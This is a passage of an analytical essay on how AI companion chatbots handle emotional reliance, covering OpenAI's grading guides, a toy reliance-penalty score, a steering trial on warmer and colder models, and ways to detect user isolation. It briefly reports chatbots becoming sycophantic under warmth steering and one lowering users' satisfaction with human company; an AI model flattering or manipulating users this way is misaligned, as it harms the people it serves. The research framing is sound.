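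The phrase "at the expense of" implies a counterfactual. Ana's attachment comes at the expense of her friendships only if she would otherwise have kept them up. Ben has no visitors to lose, so on a strict reading his five hours don't fit the definition's part about relationships, though they could still fit the part about wellbeing. The definition therefore allows for different circumstances, but it is hard to apply because a transcript seldom shows what the user would otherwise have been doing.

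To apply the definition, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing ideal and undesired replies. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, rating the model's replies or giving advice. OpenAI used the guides to teach and test the model, but it is unclear from its account whether it used a grader's score directly as a training objective or taught the model mainly through examples.

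The tests found large changes in how the model handled conversations that suggested emotional reliance.

| Measure | Result for the October 2025 version of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations | 97 percent of replies complied with the guide, up from 50 percent |
| Clinicians' ratings (n = 507) | 42 percent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o |
| Estimate from real conversations | About 80 percent fewer replies that fell short of the guide |

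OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* dates the two versions in the automated test to 15 August and 3 October. So once OpenAI had a score for emotional reliance, it took about seven weeks to change the model's behaviour almost completely on that test. Those versions are now old, but OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety testing for later models.

Every figure in the table measures how well replies match the guide, not whether a user rang a friend afterwards or felt less lonely a month later. A chatbot that scores 97 percent could bring a large benefit to people like Ana and a small, steady loss to people like Ben, and its score would be the same without the benefit.

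OpenAI reports that clinicians judging the quality of replies reached the same verdict 71 to 77 percent of the time across the three kinds of conversation. Perhaps some pictured a user with a family in the next room and others pictured someone like Ben, but OpenAI didn't publish their reasons.

OpenAI's sample reply is better than just telling the user to go and see people, because it ends by asking what makes talking to the chatbot easier than talking to people, which lets Ben explain that he can't leave the house. It also tells the user "you deserve connection with others too", which is true of Ben but doesn't help him tonight. The example stops at the question, so it doesn't show what the model should do with his answer, which matters most for him.

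*Our approach to the Model Spec* describes OpenAI's behaviour specification, the Model Spec, as an evolving document that combines background values with explicit rules. According to OpenAI's summary, the October 2025 changes made explicit that the model should "support and respect users' real-world relationships". This instruction is easy to apply to Ana, but when a user has no relationships to support, a model could take it as a reason to encourage new ones or as irrelevant to the conversation.

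OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* uses different wording, crediting GPT-5 with improvements in "avoiding unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". The word "unhealthy" allows for a healthy level. But how much a user relies on a chatbot is a different standard from what the user gives up for it. Ana and Ben could have the same level of reliance even if only Ana gives anything up.

OpenAI does vary its approach for one group, users under 18. *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* sets out principles for them, including promoting real-world support by "encouraging offline relationships and trusted resources". This seems a sensible default for teenagers, since most of them see classmates on most weekdays. It is much less suited to a 15-year-old whose illness keeps her out of school. A developer can try to establish a user's age, but age is only a rough guide to whether that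 user has company.

### One weight for everyone

An invented example shows how a penalty on reliance implies a view about the user's alternatives. Suppose a developer scores replies by

Score = helpfulness − λ × reliance

Helpfulness and reliance both run from 0 to 1, and λ is the amount of helpfulness the developer would give up to avoid one unit of reliance. On a Friday evening, Ana and Ben each write that they feel lonely and would like to talk. The chatbot can keep the user company (reply A) or urge the user to see a friend (reply B).

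| Reply | Helpfulness | Reliance | Score if λ = 1 | Score if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, keeps the user company | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| B, urges seeing a friend | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

With λ at 1, everyone gets reply B, and the chatbot urges Ben to do something he can't do. With λ at 0.5, everyone gets reply A, and Ana stays in when she could have gone out. The two replies tie when 0.9 − 0.6λ = 0.5 − 0.1λ, which gives λ = 0.8. Because Ana and Ben sent the same message, no value of λ makes the chatbot send B to Ana and A to Ben.

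In this example, reliance is bad because of what the user loses through it. Ana loses time with friends, which would justify a high λ. Ben has no such time to lose, so his λ should be low, though perhaps not zero, because he could lose the chatbot or come to trust its bad advice. A developer who sets λ above 0.8 treats every user who sends this message like Ana, and one who sets it below 0.8 treats them all like Ben. Choosing λ therefore means assuming what these users would do without the chatbot, even if the developer thinks of λ only as a measure of caution.

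The helpfulness scores also contain an assumption, that the user is typical. Reply B earned 0.5 because seeing a friend is good advice for most lonely people. If the grading took into account that Ben was housebound, B might get only 0.1 for helpfulness. B would then score 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 even with λ at 1, and A would score higher, at 0.3. So the problem comes more from scoring replies without information about the user than from penalising reliance.

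A small gap in scores can have a large effect on behaviour. In a common form of training, developers add a second penalty, with strength β, to keep the model close to how it behaved before. At the mathematical optimum, training multiplies the odds of B over A by e^(gap/β). Suppose the model originally gave the two replies equally often and B scores 0.1 higher. If β is 0.1, the trained model gives Ben reply B 73 percent of the time. If β is 0.02, it does so more than 99 percent of the time.

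Real graders may have dozens of rules instead of a single weight. But the same thing happens with a rule such as "mention other people whenever the user prefers the chatbot to them", because it applies to both Ana and Ben.

### Measured wellbeing

A developer could try to avoid these substitutes and score wellbeing itself, for example by giving users a questionnaire when they start and again a month later. This comes closest to W, but it still needs a comparison, and the obvious one is with the user's own past. In another invented example, Ben's illness is getting worse, and Carla has just been through a breakup.

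| User | Score at the start | After a month with the chatbot | After a month without it | Measured change | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Carla | 2 | 5 | 6 | +3 | −1 |

The chatbot slowed Ben's decline and Carla's recovery. A developer who trained it on the measured change would reward the way it treated Carla, who still improved, over the way it treated Ben, who still declined.

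Comparing users with an average works better in Carla's case. If other people who start at 2 typically reach 6 after a month without a chatbot, her 5 correctly looks like a poor result. But many people who start at 4 are having a bad week rather than a worsening illness. If people who start at 4 average 5 a month later, Ben appears to have done 1.5 points worse than he should have, though the chatbot helped him.

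A month of daily conversations contains hundreds of replies, and one questionnaire score doesn't show which of them affected it. Developers can avoid much of this problem by randomly assigning people to different versions of a model, which lets them compare whole ways of behaving instead of single replies.

### A trial of warmer and colder models

Kirk and colleagues ran such a trial between April and June 2025 using Llama-3.1-70B, an open model whose internal activity they could alter. They found a steering vector, a list of numbers. Adding it to that activity makes the model behave as if it seeks a relationship with the user, and subtracting it makes the model more distant. The warmer versions' replies included jokes, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience and apparent investment in the user.

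To find the vector, the researchers trained on 15,896 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. Steering the model this way has an advantage over instructing it to be warm or cold, because participants couldn't undo the treatment. In tests, when a simulated user asked the model halfway through to behave more like a close friend or more like a tool, the steered versions barely changed, whereas models given only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

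The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of the model, from very distant (−1) to very warm (+1). Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. The table compares the two warmer versions with the two colder ones.

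| Outcome | Warmer versions minus colder versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging, after the first conversation | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging, after the twentieth conversation | +4 points |
| How helpful | +0.2 points, not significant |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health (mainly mood, anxiety and depression) | 0.00 standard deviations (95 percent interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
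| Social health (loneliness and social contact) | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

Ratings after a single conversation would have overstated the warmer versions' lasting appeal nearly threefold. Kirk and colleagues conclude that developers who train on short-term preferences risk selecting for immediate gratification. That seems right, but collecting the ratings later wouldn't be enough, because the warmer versions were still ahead after twenty conversations. A developer who waited a month would still choose them, though by a smaller margin, with no detectable gain in users' wellbeing.

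Engagement and attachment peaked at a steering strength of +0.5 and fell at +1, so more warmth wasn't always more appealing. When Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, they found that relationship-seeking had risen by about one point a year on a ten-point scale, and that the median 2025 model matched a steering strength of about 0.28. Training on short-term ratings may explain the rise, but developers could also have made their models friendlier on purpose. The trend alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

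The researchers use "dependency" for a pattern in which someone's liking for the model falls over the month while their sadness at the end of each week's conversations grows. It appeared in 23 percent of participants. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more person shows the pattern. The figure is 11 when they compare people who discussed personal matters with a warmer version against people who discussed policy with a colder one. They call these figures the "number needed to harm", a term from epidemiology. But they counted anyone who showed both trends, however slight, and they found no average difference in wellbeing between warmer and colder versions. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model, and people can be sad to lose something that was good for them.

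Participants' behavior at the end gives weaker support than their statements. They could finish immediately or spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to the model. Forty-four percent said goodbye, but the rate didn't differ significantly between the warmer and colder versions, partly because many people with the most distant version also said goodbye.

The null result on wellbeing is informative, because the intervals rule out all but very small average effects of warmth over a month. For a developer deciding how warm to make a model, that is nearly all it needs. The warmer versions increased attachment and made people feel slightly better just after a chat, but they didn't improve their emotional or social health. The developer can draw this conclusion without knowing anybody's alternative, because W(c) cancels out just as it does with paired ratings:

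[W(warmer) − W(c)] − [W(colder) − W(c)] = W(warmer) − W(colder)

For the same reason, the result can't show whether people would be better off without the chatbot. The randomised comparison therefore doesn't support the abstract's statement that four weeks of AI use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health.

Testing that statement requires a comparison with people who didn't use the model for a month. Kirk and colleagues also studied 1,506 people who had one conversation and then none for four weeks, but they didn't assign people to the two groups at random. Compared with that group, people who discussed their personal lives every weekday ended up with about the same emotional health, and people who discussed policy ended up slightly better, by 0.09 standard deviations. If anything, this suggests a small benefit from discussing policy with the model.

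The choice of comparison also affects the results for personal conversations. They look slightly harmful compared with policy debates (by 0.06 standard deviations, in the randomised comparison) and neutral compared with a month without the model. The researchers therefore suggest that personal conversations may have an opportunity cost rather than do direct harm.

Steering also changed the model's sycophancy. When the researchers tested a wider range of strengths, from −1.5 to +1.5, its sycophancy score rose from 37 to 89 percent. Some of the apparent effect of a warm manner may therefore come from being agreed with. And at most 50 minutes a week is far from heavy use, so a null result among ordinary British adults is weak evidence about somebody like Jill Smola.

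### The case for a common rule

Even if one rule can't suit both Ana and Ben, a developer has one good reason to keep it, which is that the developer can't tell which user is which. Ana and Ben may type the same words, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* acknowledges that signs of risk can be "subtle, spread across messages, or buried" in ordinary talk. The method it describes for recognising context covered, at that point, only the risk of self-harm or harm to others, not emotional reliance.

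Rare problems are especially hard to detect. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and warns that catching a useful share of rare cases means accepting some false alarms. Suppose that among a million users, 1,000 are giving up friends or neglecting their lives for the chatbot. A detector that finds 900 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users will produce 999 false alarms, so more than half of its flags will be wrong. The people wrongly flagged may well include those like Ben, whose messages show strong attachment but who have given nothing up.

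Another reason is that some errors are very serious. OpenAI estimates that another 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that some users show signs of both self-harm and emotional reliance. Someone wrongly urged to see friends may be annoyed or hurt, but a suicidal person whom a chatbot encourages to confide in nobody else may die. Families have already sued over the deaths of young users.

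Suppose 1,000 people tell a chatbot that they prefer it to human company, and 300 of them are like Ben. If each of those 300 loses half a point of wellbeing on the evening the chatbot urges them to see friends, the total loss is 150 points. If the same advice saves the life of one of the 1,000, that clearly outweighs the loss, because one year of evenings at 3 points each adds up to more than 1,000 points.

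The weak step is the assumption that the advice saves anyone. OpenAI's published figures show that the model gives the advice far more often than it used to, but they don't show that people act on it or are safer for it. The argument from grave errors also strongly supports giving the same careful response to everyone who mentions suicide, but gives much less support to discouraging a lonely man from chatting on a Friday night. Still, the two groups overlap, so a developer can't ignore one when dealing with the other.

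A common rule is also easier to check. OpenAI argues that a published specification gives people "something concrete to examine, question, and improve". Outsiders can test whether a model follows a written rule by sending it the same message many times. Testing whether it had judged each user's social life correctly would be much harder.

The main problem is that the errors always fall on the same people. If a rule is wrong for 5 percent of users, most people never notice it, but Ben runs into it every night. Half a point an evening comes to about 180 points over a year. OpenAI's reminders to take a break during long sessions could have a similar effect, since the people with the longest sessions may include those with the least to take a break for. Ben might also move to a rival app with no such rules. Some disabled users of GPT-4o said they had lost a good deal when OpenAI changed what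 they were using.

These costs are easy to overlook because, when developers test their models, the grader counts a reply as a success if it follows the guide. A reply that urges Ben to see friends follows the guide, so his loss doesn't appear in the results as an error.

If Ana and Ben send the same message, a developer who doesn't know how their circumstances differ has a good excuse for treating them alike. That excuse is much weaker if Ben has told the chatbot, perhaps several times, that he is housebound.

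## Fitting the comparison to the individual user

To treat Ana and Ben differently, a chatbot would need information about whether each user can get human contact, wants it, and is getting less of it because of the chatbot. All three are true of Ana. Ben wants company but has none for the chatbot to reduce.

Many people fit neither pattern. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. When asked why they had turned to AI, 40 percent said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, but 62 percent said they didn't want to burden or worry anyone. So some of them had people they could call but held back. If a chatbot has only been told that such a user has friends, it will treat her like Ana and tell her to call one, without addressing her reluctance to burden them.

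The hardest thing to establish is whether chatbot use is reducing the user's contact with other people. Varadarajan and colleagues couldn't tell whether AI had displaced other support or filled a gap.

### Asking, listening and remembering

The simplest way to find out what alternatives a user has is to ask. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults about what they tell AI assistants. One said that people ask about disability but AI doesn't. Another had told ChatGPT about using a wheelchair but never named the condition, and would have done so if it had asked. For this purpose, though, a chatbot could skip the diagnosis and ask, "Is there anyone you could call or message tonight, and would you like to?" The answer would be more relevant and would leave the company with less sensitive information to store.

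People can answer such a question honestly and still be wrong. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help them, so someone who says she has nobody to call may have a cousin who would be glad to hear from her. Being asked can also hurt on a bad night, and people don't want to answer the question every evening.

The chatbot could instead rely on what users volunteer, but they often mention a need without giving the reason for it. When Taheri and colleagues asked people whether they had told an assistant about their disability, half first described an instruction they had given it, such as to leave out asterisks. A hard-of-hearing participant had never mentioned a disability, partly because it makes no difference when typing. A user may likewise be housebound without saying so.

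Even the right facts about a user may not be enough. For *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), professionals invented profiles of people who might ask a chatbot about health or money, and a model scored the safety of chatbots' answers from 1 to 7. Answers to highly vulnerable users scored 5 when the scoring model had no information about the user, but only 3 when it had the user's profile. When the user's question included up to five facts from the profile, the chatbots' answers scored almost 4. The facts people said they would mention largely matched those that professionals considered most relevant, so a poor choice of facts doesn't explain the remaining gap. However, no human experts checked the scores, and asking a chatbot for advice about debt is very different from using one for company.

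Mentioning a disability can also make the advice worse. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, gave six models everyday dilemmas, with and without a statement that the user was autistic. The statement made the models about 2.4 times as likely to advise declining a social invitation. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rate rose from 15.5 to 74.4 percent. These models are now old, but it is easy to repeat their mistake of treating a diagnosis as evidence about whether the user should seek company. The researchers also interviewed 11 autistic people, some of whom found such advice affirming, while others found it infantilising. *AccessEval* (2025) reports that the quality of models' answers also fell, by over 42 percent, when questions mentioned a mobility impairment.

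Memory across conversations saves people from repeating themselves, and seven of the 12 people Taheri and colleagues interviewed welcomed it. But one interviewee had told an assistant that caregivers prepare things in the morning, and it now ends every answer about drinking water before bed with a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap. The same person uses a power wheelchair and had told an assistant about having muscular dystrophy, but when they mentioned feeling unwell, it suggested getting up and taking a walk. A chatbot that handled Ben's isolation the same way might bring it up constantly and still urge him to go out.

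Information about the company a user has also goes out of date. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) describes a safety test that builds each user's profile by merging all the lasting health-related facts from their earlier conversations. A chatbot that profiled people's social lives this way would still list Ben as alone after his sister moved to his street. Any note about available contact should therefore be dated, and the chatbot should check it again after a few months.

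Memory also carries privacy risks. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of 80 ChatGPT users' stored memories, which found that the system had created 96 percent of the entries without being asked, and that 35 percent of users had health information stored. One of their own participants had described a disability in an assistant's instructions, was later quickly rejected for an internship at the company that made the assistant, and wondered whether the company had looked at the chat history. A record that somebody lives alone, can't go out and has no visitors would also be useful to a fraudster.

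Users can see and correct a setting more easily than a memory. They could write "don't suggest going out" or "remind me to ring my sister on Sundays" without mentioning a disability. But a setting doesn't help people who never open the menu, and the assistant may not follow it. One participant described a wheelchair and an eye tracker in their instructions, and the assistant still sometimes suggested things that wouldn't work. Ana could also use a setting to block advice that would help her.

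The remaining option is to infer a user's circumstances from text. Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, gave ten models a month of private Instagram messages from each of 80 adolescents and had them predict the adolescents' answers to questionnaires. The models had some success predicting what messages show directly, such as hostility from peers. Their predictions of social support and belonging had almost no correlation with the answers, or a negative one. The models often treated a kind message as a sign that the recipient felt supported.

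Larger models might do better, but a companion chatbot usually has less information, since it sees only the user's conversations with itself. In *Why Are We Lonely?* (2026), GPT-5 labeled Reddit posts for signs of loneliness. It was right 76 to 80 percent of the time overall, but only 47 to 63 percent of the time when the correct label was "no".

Inferring a disability is riskier, because a wrong guess may insult the user and a correct one may reveal something they chose not to mention. Even a correct guess doesn't show whether the user sees friends. *Tailored to you* (2026) warns that models' inferences about users can lead to stereotyping, though its experiment didn't test this, because the researchers told the models not to speculate. If a user's messages hint that they can't go out, the chatbot has good reason to ask whether they have company, but not to assume the answer.

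### Looking for isolation in a transcript

Some researchers hope to detect harmful reliance from conversations alone. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) compiled two lists from earlier research. The first has 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance, such as treating the AI as uniquely understanding or letting it decide whether one's feelings are justified. The second has 35 harms, including loneliness, dependency and isolation. They keep the lists separate because people can rely heavily on a chatbot without coming to harm.

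The researchers excluded transcripts that were purely role-play and applied both lists to the remaining 114, which 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated. Three to five people labelled each transcript, and the researchers kept labels that a majority supported. At least one overreliance behaviour appeared in 63 percent of transcripts, but in only about 10 percent of users' messages. Five transcripts contained 61 percent of those messages. Harms appeared in 12 transcripts.

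The researchers then tested whether three open models could detect the 14 behaviours. They gave each model a message, with up to five messages before and after it, and had the model classify whether the message showed a particular behaviour. They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases found. For 12 behaviours, at least one combination of model and instructions scored 0.70 or higher and met a second standard that also counted correct rejections. The behaviour closest to displacement is users indicating that they have less need to talk to other people, and no combination detected any of the five messages that showed it.

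These scores probably overstate how well the detectors would work in use. Nguyen and colleagues chose the best combination for each behaviour on the same data they used to report its accuracy. They also made one in five test messages a real case, far more than in ordinary conversation. The best detector for emotional dependence found 78 percent of cases, and 79 percent of its flags were correct. But only 1.4 percent of users' messages in the transcripts showed emotional dependence. If the detector missed cases and raised false alarms at the same rates there, only about 18 percent of its flags would be correct. The true figure could be higher, because half of the negative examples in the test were deliberately difficult.

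The list of harms defines isolation as separation from other people that "arises within or is intensified through the interaction" and reduces contact with them. The labellers found no cases. This is weak evidence of how often chatbots isolate people, partly because many of the transcripts covered too little time for someone to lose touch with friends. Among the 63 donors whose files had usable dates, the median chat history covered about a tenth of a day.

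Longer transcripts would help, but no transcript alone can show that chatbot use caused isolation. Suppose Ana and Ben both write, "You're the only one I've talked to this week," but Ana turned down two invitations and Ben had none. If Ana mentions her friends less and less over six months, the chatbot may have replaced them, or they may have moved away, or she may be talking more about work. Even a message as clear as "I cancelled dinner to talk to you" covers only one evening, and doesn't show how much contact she would have had without the chatbot.

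One of Nguyen and colleagues' examples of negative emotions has a similar problem. A user told a chatbot that they hadn't realised how lonely they were until they started talking to it. Noticing loneliness isn't the same as becoming lonelier, and it might lead someone to call a friend. The researchers accept that transcripts can miss displacement that users don't mention, and suggest combining transcripts with usage records and questionnaires.

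### When to encourage contact

A chatbot will therefore often have to choose a reply without knowing the user's circumstances. Suppose a user says that he is lonely, and the chatbot can either keep him company or encourage him to see someone. Let *p* be the chance that the contact it suggests is within his reach. In this invented example, encouragement gains 2 points if contact is within reach, which is the difference between Ana's evening with friends and her evening with the chatbot. It costs 1 point if contact is out of reach, because it reminds him of what he can't have. Compared with keeping him company, the average effect of encouragement is

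2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

With these numbers, the chatbot should encourage contact if 2p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/3, even when contact is probably out of reach.

More generally, if the gain is *g* and the cost is *h*, the threshold is h / (g + h).

| Situation | Gain if contact is within reach | Cost if it isn't | Encourage if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suggestion | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| A suggestion that hurts more | 2 | 4 | 0.67 |
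| A suggestion the user has heard many times | 0.5 | 2 | 0.80 |

A value of 1 for *h* can be far too low. One woman in the study by Nguyen and colleagues told a chatbot about her problems, and it encouraged her to see a therapist. She replied that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. The researchers argue that a system should need stronger evidence for more intrusive interventions. The formula gives the same result, because the threshold rises with *h*.

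Repetition also changes *p*, which falls each time the user doesn't act on the suggestion. A chatbot that repeats the suggestion every night is ignoring this evidence. Suppose *p* starts at 0.5, and people with contact within reach act on a suggestion 40 percent of the time. If the user doesn't act on the first suggestion, *p* falls to 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38. If he doesn't act on the second either, it falls to about 0.26, which is below even the original threshold.

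Asking first often works better than guessing. If asking reduces the user's benefit by 0.2 points and he answers correctly, the average gain is 2*p* − 0.2, because the chatbot encourages only people who can act on the suggestion. With these numbers, asking is better than keeping him company when *p* is above 0.1, and better than encouraging him without asking when *p* is below 0.8.

The chatbot could also offer to help him contact someone remotely. Suppose it knows only that he rarely leaves home, and estimates a 30 percent chance that he could see someone in person and an 80 percent chance that he could phone or message someone. Remote contact gains him 1 point, compared with 2 for seeing someone in person, but an offer to help write a message loses him only 0.5 points if he has nobody to send it to.

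| Reply | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Keep him company | 0 |
| Encourage him to see someone | 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 |
| Offer to help him phone or message someone | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.7 |

The offer does best because he is more likely to be able to accept it, and he can keep chatting while he waits for an answer. For Ana, who can almost certainly see her friends, encouraging her to go out would still be better.

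A little evidence supports suggesting particular people to contact. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with higher odds of contacting a trusted person afterwards (an odds ratio of 2.0, where 1 means no link). Suggestions of professional or crisis support showed no such link. Chatbots may suggest friends more often to users who mention having them, so this doesn't show that the suggestion works. The researchers propose testing chatbots that ask what makes contact difficult, or help the user draft a short message. If Ben has nobody to message, the suggestion needs to point him to a service that provides contact, such as the student callers who phoned Meals on Wheels clients.

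### The user's own considered view

Another approach is to rely on the user's own considered view instead of a comparison someone else has chosen. If Ben understands what he gains and loses by using the chatbot and, on reflection, is content to rely on it, then perhaps nobody else's comparison should override his view.

Users know things about their alternatives that nobody else does. The man who told interviewers that he didn't have to wear a social mask with Replika knows how much effort an evening with people takes him. Disabled adults also have good reason to resent a chatbot that second-guesses how they spend their evenings. Nguyen and colleagues warn that calling a pattern of use "overreliance" can rest on assumptions about how people ought to seek support, and that this matters most for people with few other options.

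The main objection is that people's preferences adapt to poor options. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences, and the usual example is Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The Replika user who had settled into going out as little as she could might have said she was content at home, yet she valued the plan for going out that she made with Replika. A chatbot can also influence the view it is asking about, as the sycophantic one did by lowering users' satisfaction with human company.

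Adaptive preferences are a reason to ask better questions, but a weak reason to ignore the answers. "Are you happy with how much we talk?" invites Ben to accept what he has. "If someone could visit on Thursdays, would you want that?" is more likely to reveal a wish he has stopped mentioning. It would also be unfair to suspect only disabled people of having adaptive preferences, since Ana's may have adapted to her chatbot as much as Ben's have to his flat.

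Users may also falsely claim to be isolated to justify their use. Ana could tell the chatbot that she has no friends so that it stops mentioning them. The chatbot can't check, and if it demanded proof, it would have to ask Ben for medical records before keeping him company. With the original numbers, believing such claims is better on average if fewer than a third of the people who make them have company within reach. A false claim would also mostly harm Ana herself, and she knows that it is false.

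A user's view should carry less weight in an emergency. Varadarajan and colleagues had people rank six possible replies to a message about suicidal thoughts. People who had had no such thoughts in the past year ranked replies that offered crisis resources or a human an average of 1.3 ranks above replies that continued the conversation. Among those with two or more markers of risk, the difference was only 0.07 ranks. Some had practical reasons to fear professional help. One feared that nobody would look after their husband, who has Alzheimer's disease, if they went into hospital. A chatbot can take that reason seriously and still give the crisis number.

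On an ordinary lonely evening, what the user thinks on reflection seems the best guide to what the chatbot should do. Ben is making the best of poor options, but that doesn't justify failing to improve them.

### A trial that could supply the numbers

Nobody has measured the benefit and harm that the threshold depends on. A trial could estimate them by using clinics, patient groups and meal deliveries to recruit people with little human contact, including people under 65 with chronic illnesses. Before assigning participants to groups, the researchers would record who could visit, phone or message each of them in a typical week, and when. They would measure loneliness separately.

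They would then randomly assign participants to one of several groups.

| Group | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Life as usual | What the chatbot adds when nobody provides anything else |
| Audio plays | Whether conversation matters, or just having something to do |
| Regular calls from a trained person | How the chatbot compares with human contact a town could provide |
| Chatbot for up to 20 minutes a day | The effect of light use |
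| Chatbot for up to 3 hours a day | The effect of allowing heavy use |
| Calls and up to 3 hours of chatbot use | Whether either makes the other less useful |

The researchers would set the daily limits, but participants would choose when to chat and how much of the limit to use, which is closer to real use than a required daily conversation. Some people with the higher limit would use little of it, so the comparison would show the effect of allowing heavy use rather than the effect of heavy use itself.

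A second random assignment within the chatbot groups would determine how the chatbot responds when someone says they are lonely. It could encourage them to see people, ask what contact is possible, offer to help them phone or message someone, or just keep them company. Comparing the effects of these replies among people with different amounts of available contact would give estimates of *g* and *h*.

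The trial should last at least a year, because friendships and carers' habits change slowly. Researchers would measure loneliness both just after chats and over the previous fortnight, and would count calls, online contact and visits, including those from relatives and carers. At the end, they could ask a random half of the people still using the chatbot to pause for two weeks, free to resume at any time. They could then use the pause to estimate the effect of stopping, separately from the effect of never having started, which they would estimate from the life-as-usual group.

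Such a trial would have to be large. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups takes about 400 people in each. Detecting a difference of 0.2 in the effect between people with more and less available contact takes about 1,600 in each, or nearly 10,000 across six groups. The French trial enrolled more people than that, but housebound people are much harder to recruit. If money ran short, it would make sense to drop the audio plays before the human calls, since a council choosing what to fund needs the comparison with calls more.
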